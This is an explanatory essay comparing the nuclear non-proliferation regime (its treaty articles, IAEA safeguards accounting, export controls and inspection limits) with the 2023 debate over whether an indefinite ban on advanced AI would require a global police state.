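# Why the ban on spreading nuclear weapons did not become a tyranny, and whether a ban on advanced AI could do the same

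## The nuclear ban and why some expected it to need a world police

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids most states to build nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968, came into force in 1970 and now covers nearly every country. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that member states are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Governments have answered suspected violations with sanctions, and sometimes with war. A ban backed by inspections and penalties like these is a coercive prohibition.

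Since 1945 people have worried that a coercive prohibition strong enough to hold everywhere would turn into tyranny, meaning general political control that reaches beyond the banned thing into how people live, speak and govern themselves, and that they cannot contest or remove. In 1946 American officials proposed an international body that would own or run everything dangerous in atomic energy, from the uranium mine onward. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government and was ready to threaten war to get one. Neither the international body nor the world government came about. The worry returned in 2023 in a dispute over an AI ban, that is, an international prohibition of no fixed length on building AI systems above some level of capability or training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model). Critics argued that such a ban could last only under a global police state.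 The nuclear regime is the obvious case to cite against them, because it has lasted for more than fifty years without producing a world police.

### What the treaty forbids and what it gives

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which in practice means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, they may not hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help any other state get them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to accept such weapons, make them or seek help in making them. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, and this exemption did much to shape the regime.

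Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, seals, cameras and inspections) on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory or under its control. Their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that the state is keeping its promise not to divert nuclear energy to weapons, and they must avoid hampering its economic or technological development. The article also bars all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed for making fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb), unless the material will be under safeguards.

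In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible trade in equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X lets any member leave with three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. The departing state must say which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it judges those events for itself. The article also called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue, and on 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

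An amendment to the treaty binds only the members that ratify it, so a majority cannot add to the duties of a state that objects. The treaty contains no penalties. It places duties only on states, and no article makes an individual answerable to an international body.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, before the NPT existed, to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy and to check that the agency's help was not used for military purposes. The NPT then gave it the much larger job of verification. The agency answers to a Board of Governors drawn from its member states. It has inspectors but no police or soldiers, and the inspectors work within limits that states have agreed to.

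### The authority that would have owned the mines

The first people to study the problem closely would have expected this arrangement to fail. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary, to prepare for talks in the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In about seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first considered the idea most people had at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to look for cheating, and unanimously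 rejected it.

The consultants' main reason was political. Much of the work is the same whether it leads to a power station or a bomb. If states could lawfully produce fissile material and had only promised not to put it in weapons, each would have to rely on its rivals' good faith. Suspicion alone would give a government a motive to start a secret programme. They did not believe any inspectorate, however ingenious, could cope with that pressure.

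The consultants also worked out what inspectors would have to do if inspection were the only safeguard, and this part of the report contains an early form of the police-state worry. Every stage from ore to weapon would need some control. The consultants cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium in gas form, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people of any rank, as well as accounts and instruments. They would need to know where scientists and many technologists were and who employed them, and would probably have to keep track of students too. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would want the job, since most of it would be auditing and looking for signs of bad faith.

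The consultants proposed moving the dangerous work from national control to an international Atomic Development Authority, starting with raw materials, while leaving as much freedom as possible to national and private research. They chose a world body that owns mines, which sounds more oppressive than a team of inspectors, partly so that there would be less to inspect. If only the authority may lawfully run an enrichment plant, anyone else's plant is a violation, and nobody has to investigate what the owner means to do with it. The scheme also depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants conceded that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

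President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests. Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His proposal, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority's control over dangerous activities and gave it power to license and inspect all other atomic work. Only the authority would have the right to do research on atomic explosives.

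Baruch's large addition was punishment. He listed offences that ranged from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the authority's work, and asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block such penalties with its veto in the Security Council, so Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps much sooner, and that a long debate would leave other states no chance to act. He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which were then under way. Success with the bomb might open the way to controlling biological and chemical weapons and, Baruch hoped, eventually war itself.

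### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, countered with a proposal that states first outlaw the bomb. At the end of July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private committee meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that any sanctions should come from the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

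Molotov had some grounds for this. International control would begin with raw materials, and Acheson's committee had pointed out that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the authority started work. Baruch offered to stop only once the controls were in operation and the punishments in place. The other states would therefore have had to open their mines while the one nuclear power still had its arsenal. In a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, however, the consultants wrote that nearly everything that made the American position a preferred one would disappear over a period of years.

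The objection closest to the fear of tyranny came from Gromyko in early 1947. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper article of the time, reports that he argued unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He added that the Soviet Union could not allow such a body to meddle in a state's economic life.

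By then the plan had little chance of taking effect. The UN commission had adopted it on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). It still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

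It is hard to say how much the sovereignty objection mattered. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files that show a government anxious not to look obstructive. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control within the Security Council system. But a milder plan might well have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either.

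The treaty that states signed in 1968 looks more like the scheme the consultants had rejected than the one they recommended. Governments kept their mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and most of them promised not to make bombs. Inspectors check whether they keep that promise, and the permanent members of the Security Council still have their veto. The consultants had predicted that the conditions surrounding such a system would destroy it, but it has survived even though some states have cheated.

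### From Russell to the argument about AI

Russell started from the same fear as Baruch and went further. He had been a steadfast pacifist in the First World War, but as the AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett recounts in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), between 1945 and 1948 he came to believe that only a world government could avert nuclear destruction, and that the West should threaten to bomb Moscow if the Soviet Union would not accept one. Russell later gave this up, and Barnett notes that a world with several nuclear powers did not bring the annihilation that had seemed inevitable. But in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), Russell still wanted a world authority with irresistible military power, though he now wanted nations to create it by voluntary agreement.

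Barnett meant the story as a warning to people who fear AI. The essay was part of an online debate about pausing AI development that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023. It argued against a pause with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. "Advanced" meant able to do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. Barnett put the chance of such a pause at between 10% and 50%.

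The argument starts with the price of computation, which has been falling for decades. A training run that only a giant company can afford today will eventually be affordable for a great many people. Barnett thought that human-level AI might one day cost about a million dollars to train. An international ban on hardware could raise prices, but continued progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Once trained, the system would be easy to copy and might run on a consumer device.

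Algorithms also improve, and Barnett thought this would be harder to stop. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with less computation. These improvements come largely from small experiments and from papers that researchers share freely, so there is no large facility to inspect. To halt this progress, enforcers would have to stop people from working on ideas and sharing them, and so suppress, in Barnett's words, "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

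Countries would also be tempted to break a ban on AI. Barnett compared this to tax havens, which persist although most governments would like to be rid of them, because a small country gains so much by being one. The gain from AI could be far larger. A country that built it alone might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Barnett inferred that sovereign states could not maintain a ban for long. A lasting ban would probably require a world government, and creating one might mean war with the countries that refused to join.

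Together, these steps lead to surveillance of ordinary people, because if anyone with modest equipment can do the forbidden thing and has a strong reason to, the enforcers have to watch everyone. As an illustration, Barnett used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined "freedom tag", which every citizen would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send a continuous feed to computers, and officers would look into anything suspicious and could dispatch police. Barnett feared that the damage would outlast the ban, and pointed to East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affect how people vote.

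Barnett called a global police state "plausibly" the only way to keep up a pause for more than a few decades, but did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting one. While frontier training still needs huge data centres, a government can watch those and leave everyone else alone. The case for watching people becomes strong only once cheap hardware and better algorithms have made the data centres unnecessary. Someone who wants a ten-year ban can therefore accept the whole argument and still deny that it applies to their proposal.

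Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in the same debate. According to *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the exchange, Belrose argued that most treaties of this kind fail and that one that succeeded would involve some level of global tyranny. Belrose expected illegal laboratories inside the countries that paused and growing hostility towards those that did not, until governments might be tempted to attack a rival before its research got too far. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

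### The first replies

David Manheim, who favoured regulation with the power to stop dangerous AI systems, answered Belrose by pointing to past treaties. According to Alexander, Manheim argued that most such treaties do some good even when they fall short of their full aims, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. Manheim cited arms limitation treaties and the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. States also restrict nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons, and these restrictions have not led to a world dictatorship either.

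The record of past bans is real evidence, but each ban covered a particular thing. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants. If AI comes to need neither, we could learn little from the success of uranium controls about what enforcing an AI ban would take.

Other replies doubted that states would ever go so far. Under Barnett's essay, a commenter whom others call Zach wrote that people and states would almost certainly rather end a pause than live under totalitarianism, and that he found it very hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to anything like Bostrom's tags. Alexander called it silly to worry about world dictatorships. He argued that global treaties fail because states don't sign them or because they don't work, and that people who dislike AI might support a ban, but not once it interfered with their laptops and gaming machines. The Baruch plan fits this description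 fairly well, since it was the strongest authority anyone formally proposed for the atom, and the states it would have bound never agreed to it.

Barnett was not persuaded. He answered that about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian governments had ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China in the last century. These examples show that such governments are fairly common within countries, but the prediction about AI requires rival states to hand their power to a single government, which the examples don't show.

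The essay itself contains a more awkward point for Barnett. One of the three ways it gives for a long pause to come about is ordinary regulation that gets steadily stricter. This happened without a police state to American nuclear power, where capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. Alexander says something similar about housing in California. People a century ago, he says, would have thought that only a hypercompetent police state could stop houses from being built, but the state's regulators have largely done it. Reactors and houses are large and stay in one place, so the comparison supports an AI ban only as long as the same is true of training runs.

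The reply that states would give up first also has a drawback, which is that it protects people from tyranny by letting the ban collapse. Alexander accepted this and expected any pause to be temporary, because sooner or later technology would let people train advanced AI on almost anything, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or let it happen. Supporters of a lasting ban need a case in which a prohibition held for decades and its enforcers stayed within bounds, and the nuclear regime is their best candidate.

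### Four questions to put to any ban

"Police state" is too loose a term for judging such a case, because it could describe a regime that treats one country brutally and leaves the rest of the world alone, or one that is gentle everywhere but impossible to escape. Four questions distinguish such regimes, and the answer to each is a matter of degree.

1. **Whom does the regime watch and punish?** The NPT places its duties on states. Baruch wanted to be able to punish individuals too, and under Bostrom's tags the authorities watch everybody. The formal answer may not be the whole answer, because sanctions on a government also hurt the people it rules, and a government may police its own citizens in order to keep an international promise.

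2. **Does its power reach beyond the banned thing?** This concerns the regime's mandate, meaning the purposes and powers that states have given to an international body, and also what the body or its strongest members do in practice. Article III confines safeguards to one purpose. Baruch hoped that control of the bomb would lead on to control of other weapons. A ban on AI that had to suppress research papers would have reached a long way into speech.

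3. **Can those under it refuse, contest or leave?** On paper an NPT member can reject an amendment and can withdraw at three months' notice. A right to leave is worth less if other states will bomb or starve whoever uses it, so the price of leaving counts as well as the rule. Citizens are in a different position from their governments, since a state may be free to quit a treaty while the people inside it have no say.

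4. **Is there a single holder of power who cannot be removed?** Russell's world government would have been one, with no rival army left to resist it. Baruch's authority would have stood somewhere nearer to that than the IAEA does, because it would have owned the dangerous plants and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Where several governments must agree before anyone acts, and can fall out with one another, a regime may do serious harm and still lack the means to make its rule permanent.

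## Controlling a few materials made in a few places

The NPT's inspectors rely on the same fact as the consultants' plan of 1946, that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. In practice every nuclear weapon, including hydrogen bombs, needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody can mine either one. Mined uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the variety that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to the 3% to 5% that most nuclear power stations use, or to the roughly 90% that weapon builders want. Plutonium forms in uranium-fuelled reactors as they run, but it stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing.

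A country that has only reactors still faces a hard step before it can make a nuclear weapon. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Findings on Plutonium* explains that it would have to enrich its fresh fuel further or extract plutonium from a large mass of highly radioactive spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore chokepoints, meaning scarce inputs or production steps that every route to the banned thing must include. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, but only about a dozen enrich uranium, and fewer still reprocess spent fuel on any scale.

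For decades both kinds of plant were very hard to hide. The first American diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, covered more than forty acres. A reprocessing plant has to work by remote control behind thick concrete, since fresh spent fuel would quickly kill anyone standing beside it. Japan began building one at Rokkasho in 1993. The owner has postponed completion more than two dozen times and spent some three trillion yen, around $20 billion, on construction.

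Such projects leave traces. Satellites photograph the building work, foreign suppliers notice odd orders, and microscopic particles of processed material settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors wipe those surfaces and check the samples for signs of undeclared work. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a network of 26 qualified laboratories helps the agency analyse its samples.

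Enrichment has become easier to hide, though. Gas centrifuges, which have replaced diffusion, need far less floor space and electricity. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. They had built the hall inside an existing building at Yongbyon, a site that foreign satellites had watched for years. So a determined government can hide a plant for a while, but building one still takes the resources of a government.

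### An audit of metal, powder and gas

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. Most NPT members have met their Article III duty by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and each begins by declaring all its civilian nuclear material. Plant operators report to a national authority, which keeps the country's accounts and sends them to the IAEA with the design of each plant. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes how inspectors then compare the design with the actual plant to confirm that the information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant.

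At set intervals the operator takes stock, and the inspectors work out a material balance:

*opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock = material unaccounted for*

The balance is rarely exactly zero in a plant that handles loose material, because every measurement has some error and a little material sticks inside the equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is bigger than these causes can explain. The IAEA routinely evaluates the balance at every such plant that holds or handles more than one significant quantity. A significant quantity is the amount of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, at which the agency says the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

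Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on what they have already checked. The seals show on the next visit whether anyone has opened a container, though they can't prevent it. Cameras cover the places where material could move. In some storage areas a laser curtain detects anyone who enters, and many instruments send their data straight to the agency's offices.

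Inspectors also take their own measurements, usually of a random sample. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A diverter who wants 8 kg must empty four of them. An inspector who wants at least a 90% chance of picking one of those four must test 44 cans. The diverter could instead skim a little from every can, which a quick radiation check might miss, so inspectors measure some cans more precisely and send a few small samples to a laboratory.

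Once a year the agency compares all this with satellite images, trade data and other information and publishes its conclusions. In 2024 IAEA safeguards covered 190 states. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, which it does only when it is also satisfied that the state has no hidden programme. For another 92 it reached that conclusion only about the material the state had declared. It drew narrower conclusions about the five nuclear-weapon states and about India, Israel and Pakistan, where it checks only particular sites or materials. It drew no conclusion about the remaining 15, which had little or no nuclear material and an old form of agreement that gives the agency too little information. These findings are about countries and their material, not named people.

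### How much, and how soon

The significant quantity is the size of loss inspectors look for, and a timeliness goal is how quickly they should find it. The agency considers how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon when it sets this goal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel* puts the strictest goal at one month, for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been through a reactor since their production. Other material would take longer to turn into a weapon, so the agency traditionally allows more time.

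| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more), not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals set the basic schedule for inspections. Inspectors visit a store of separated plutonium about once a month and check low-enriched uranium about once a year. They have traditionally visited power reactors with spent fuel in their ponds every three months. Once the agency is satisfied that a state has no hidden programme, it can inspect less often.

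For each such state, IAEA analysts now estimate how long every plausible route to fissile material would take, and they assign more visits to the routes that are short or involve the most sensitive material. This follows the standard safeguards agreement, which calls for the agency to concentrate on material from which someone could readily make a weapon and to keep other checks to a minimum. When the agency revised its plans for 45 states in this way, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

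Iran is the current example of a missed goal. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded the government of the one-month limit and said the check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. In September 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear sites for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports the agency's estimate of Iran's most highly enriched stock before the fighting: 440.9 kg of uranium, at levels as high as 60%. That is roughly ten significant quantities. Grossi wanted inspectors to start by checking whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing, whenever they regained access.

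### Where the accounting breaks

Auditing is easiest at power reactors, because their fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, and hardest in plants that handle material as liquid, powder or gas. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to take 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of spent fuel is plutonium, so at full capacity the plant would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or a thousand significant quantities. If the measurements are accurate to within 1%, which is about what the agency expects of a reprocessing plant, the accounts can be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, at the end of the year even if nobody has taken anything.

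The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger than 80 kg. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter, then inspectors must ignore any gap smaller than 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, to keep false alarms down to 5%. They would have a 95% chance of noticing a real loss only if it reached twice that threshold, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

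Balancing the accounts every month helps, because the plant handles about 670 kg in a month and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But someone could divert a little each month. And if an instrument reads slightly high every month, its errors add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

Gaps of this size have occurred. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not fully account for about 70 kg, much of which had stuck inside its equipment. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed concrete cell, and the operator did not discover the leak until April 2005, about eight months after it began. Nobody had stolen anything in either case, but gaps this large and long-lasting could have hidden a theft.

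In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* attributes this to political as well as technical obstacles. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that inspectors still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The project was campaigning against the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, but the arithmetic above gives its conclusion a good deal of support.

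To compensate, the agency monitors the process as well as the totals. Inspectors check the pipework during construction, before concrete hides it. Once the plant is running, instruments track the liquid from tank to tank and cameras watch for undeclared movements. At Rokkasho, the IAEA helps run an on-site laboratory so that inspectors need not send every sample to Austria. Someone who wanted to divert plutonium would have to evade all these checks and falsify the accounts as well. It is hard to quantify how much safer this makes the plant, and the extra checks do not reduce the 1% measurement error.

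The governments that inspectors have caught cheating mostly relied on undeclared work, as Iraq did with its hidden programme. The audit may therefore deter governments from stealing material from declared plants, even though it might not detect the theft. But a successful diversion might never have come to light, which weakens this evidence.

The more dependable protection is to have few reprocessing plants, but for a time governments were planning more. In 1980 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, counted nine other nations that had reprocessed spent fuel or were developing plans to, and found that plutonium lacked effective international safeguards. Many of those plans were later scaled back or abandoned, largely because fresh uranium stayed cheap and reprocessing was expensive. The number of plants therefore stayed small partly through luck in the uranium market.

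### The second gate

Safeguards protect material that a state has declared. Export controls make it harder for the state to buy the means of producing more in secret. Article III of the NPT makes safeguards a condition of such sales, but the treaty does not list the equipment it covers. In 1971 a group of supplier states, chaired by the Swiss official Claude Zangger, began to draft a list. The Zangger Committee published its "trigger list" in 1974, so called because the sale of anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

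In the same year India, which had never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 the main exporters started meeting in London, including France, which was also outside the treaty then. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines in 1978. These went further than the trigger list by asking members to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants even to buyers who accept safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme, the group added controls on goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as certain machine tools.

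Forty-eight governments now belong to the group. It works by consensus, its guidelines are not a treaty, and it has no officers who could search a ship. Each government licenses its own exporters and prosecutes its own smugglers, so a company that wants to sell a vacuum pump abroad applies to its own government, not to an international body.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around these controls. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and went home with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. From the late 1980s Khan and a network of foreign businessmen sold the technology, first to Iran and later to Libya and North Korea. They split orders into components that each looked harmless and used Dubai to hide where goods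 were going. They also had parts made at a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group.

American and British intelligence eventually infiltrated the network. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December the Libyan government gave up its programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. By then the network had been selling for more than fifteen years.

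Libya bought large numbers of centrifuge parts on the black market but never had a working enrichment plant because, unlike Iran, it lacked the engineers to build and run one. Export controls had slowed these governments and raised their costs, but the few dozen people who ran the black market were able to evade them.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and to maintain export controls. This brought the regime closer to regulating individuals than the NPT does, although national police and courts still handle the cases. Most of the new duties fell on the few people who make or trade specialised equipment.

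### How few people it takes

According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states in 2025. It kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals. In 2024, it checked more than 1,380 sites. The latest exact figure for time in the field is from 2023, when inspectors spent 14,302 days on verification, equivalent to about 39 people working every day of the year.

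The IAEA says it has a core group of more than 275 inspectors. They belong to a safeguards department that had 848 staff in 2023, in an agency of about 2,500 people, according to CNN. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, with no increase for inflation. Ireland, with a little over five million people, has about 14,000 police officers and spends more than €2 billion a year on its force. That is about fifty officers for each inspector the IAEA can send anywhere in the world, and more than ten times the agency's verification budget.

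The comparison somewhat understates the size of the regime, because the agency's budget leaves out the national regulators who license plants, the guards at the gates, the customs officers and the intelligence services that tracked Khan. The IAEA acknowledges that safeguards depend largely on how well national authorities keep their accounts of nuclear material. Even so, these bodies are mostly small and specialised, and ordinary people seldom deal with them.

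The agency now has about 300 inspectors for the whole world, the number that the consultants of 1946 cited for a single diffusion plant. Cameras, remote sensors and random sampling explain some of the difference. Governments have also settled for less certainty than the consultants thought necessary. An inspectorate that had to account for the last 8 kg at every large plant would be far bigger and more intrusive, and might still fail.

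But even a much larger inspectorate would have no reason to watch the public. In 2024 the agency visited 1,380 sites, about one for every six million people on earth. A physics graduate cannot enrich a useful amount of uranium in a garage, so nobody needs to search garages or keep a register of physics graduates. The ban can leave nearly everyone alone because very few people have the material or any practical way to make it.

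## What inspectors may ask and where they may go

Most people will never meet an IAEA inspector, but the staff of reactors and enrichment plants meet them regularly. Badly controlled inspectors could copy a company's designs, pass a country's secrets to a rival or hold up production. Governments had to deal with these dangers in 1970, when the NPT had just come into force and the agency had no standard agreement for carrying it out. A committee open to all the agency's members wrote one between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board of Governors approved it by consensus that April. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement follows this document, INFCIRC/153.

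West Germany and Japan, which had ambitious nuclear industries and were giving up the option of a bomb, worried especially about industrial spying. Other states wanted tougher inspections. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes the protocol as a compromise between these camps that inevitably left gaps. Most of its limits protect the inspected state but also hinder the agency.

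### The limits in the standard agreement

Paragraphs 1 and 2 repeat the treaty's "exclusive purpose" of checking for diversion to weapons. An inspector who notices a new type of tank or signs of tax fraud therefore has no authority to look into it. Some military uses of uranium are also outside the agency's authority, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear-powered submarines. Under paragraph 14, a state can take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. It must report the quantity and promise not to make weapons from the material, but the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) mentions talks between Australia and the agency on such an arrangement.

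Paragraph 4 forbids undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear work. A later paragraph applies this rule to inspectors, who may not run any equipment themselves or give orders to the staff. If they need a valve opened, they have to ask the operator.

Under paragraph 5, the agency must keep what it learns confidential. It may share details only with the Board and with staff who need them for their work, and it may publish a summary of a country's nuclear material only if both the Board and the country agree. These limits make it harder for one government to use inspectors to spy on another's industry, but they also leave the public dependent on the Board for information. In June 2026, for example, Australia had to ask the Board to release the agency's statement of its conclusions for 2025.

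Under paragraph 7, the state keeps the accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks them with its own measurements. The agency does not license companies or punish their employees, and a plant manager answers only to the national regulator. The weakness is that a government that wants to cheat can falsify its accounts, so the agency's measurements matter a great deal.

Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, so it cannot collect documents in case they become useful later. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can insist that inspectors study it on the state's own premises.

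Paragraph 9 requires the state's consent to each inspector. The agency proposes people by name, with their nationality and qualifications, and the state has thirty days to answer. If it objects, the agency has to propose someone else. The matter goes to the Board only if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. A state can keep out someone it suspects of spying, but it can also turn away the people who know its plants best, as Iran did with several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in September 2023.

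Paragraph 33 of the standard agreement exempts mines and ore processing. The consultants of 1946 had wanted international control to begin at the mine, but under the agreement full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. This spares miners from inspection and the agency from tracking huge amounts of low-grade material. The exemption also allowed a state to stockpile home-produced uranium concentrate without telling the agency.

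The agreement even limits how much time inspectors may spend at a plant. For a reactor, the ceiling on routine inspection is one-sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days. For a large plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, it is:

*maximum inspection days per year = 30 × √E*

Here E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium equal ordinary kilograms. For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, at 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the ceiling would be about 2,700 days, the work of nine full-time inspectors. Because of the square root, the ceiling only doubles for a plant with four times as much plutonium.

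A state can also contest what inspectors do. Its officials may accompany the inspectors, as long as they don't delay the work. The state can complain to the Board that the agency is concentrating too heavily on one plant or misreading the agreement, and it can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators whose decision binds both sides. It cannot use arbitration to overturn a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify the state's material. Before acting on such a finding, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

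### From checking declarations to looking for secrets

The agency already had the legal right and duty to apply safeguards to all of a state's nuclear material, including hidden material. In practice, inspectors looked almost entirely at material the state had declared. On routine visits they could enter only agreed "strategic points", so a government could do secret work in the building next door. It could also make and test centrifuges without telling the agency, as long as it put no uranium in them. Exporters did not have to report sales of specialised equipment to the agency. Until 1992 the standard rule required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and by then the plant might be almost complete.

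After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had exploited most of these gaps. Rosenthal and colleagues blame the agency's habits as well as the text. The agency had hardly used some of its powers, perhaps because officials assumed that national intelligence services would tell them about any secret programme.

One of these powers was the special inspection. Under paragraphs 73 and 77, the agency can ask for access to further places if it cannot do its job with the information it has. It must first consult the state, and the state has to agree. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and demand it without delay. Diplomats came to see this as an accusation that should be made only with compelling evidence.

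The agency carried out its first special inspection in Romania in 1992, at the request of the new government, which wanted to clear up what its communist predecessor had done.

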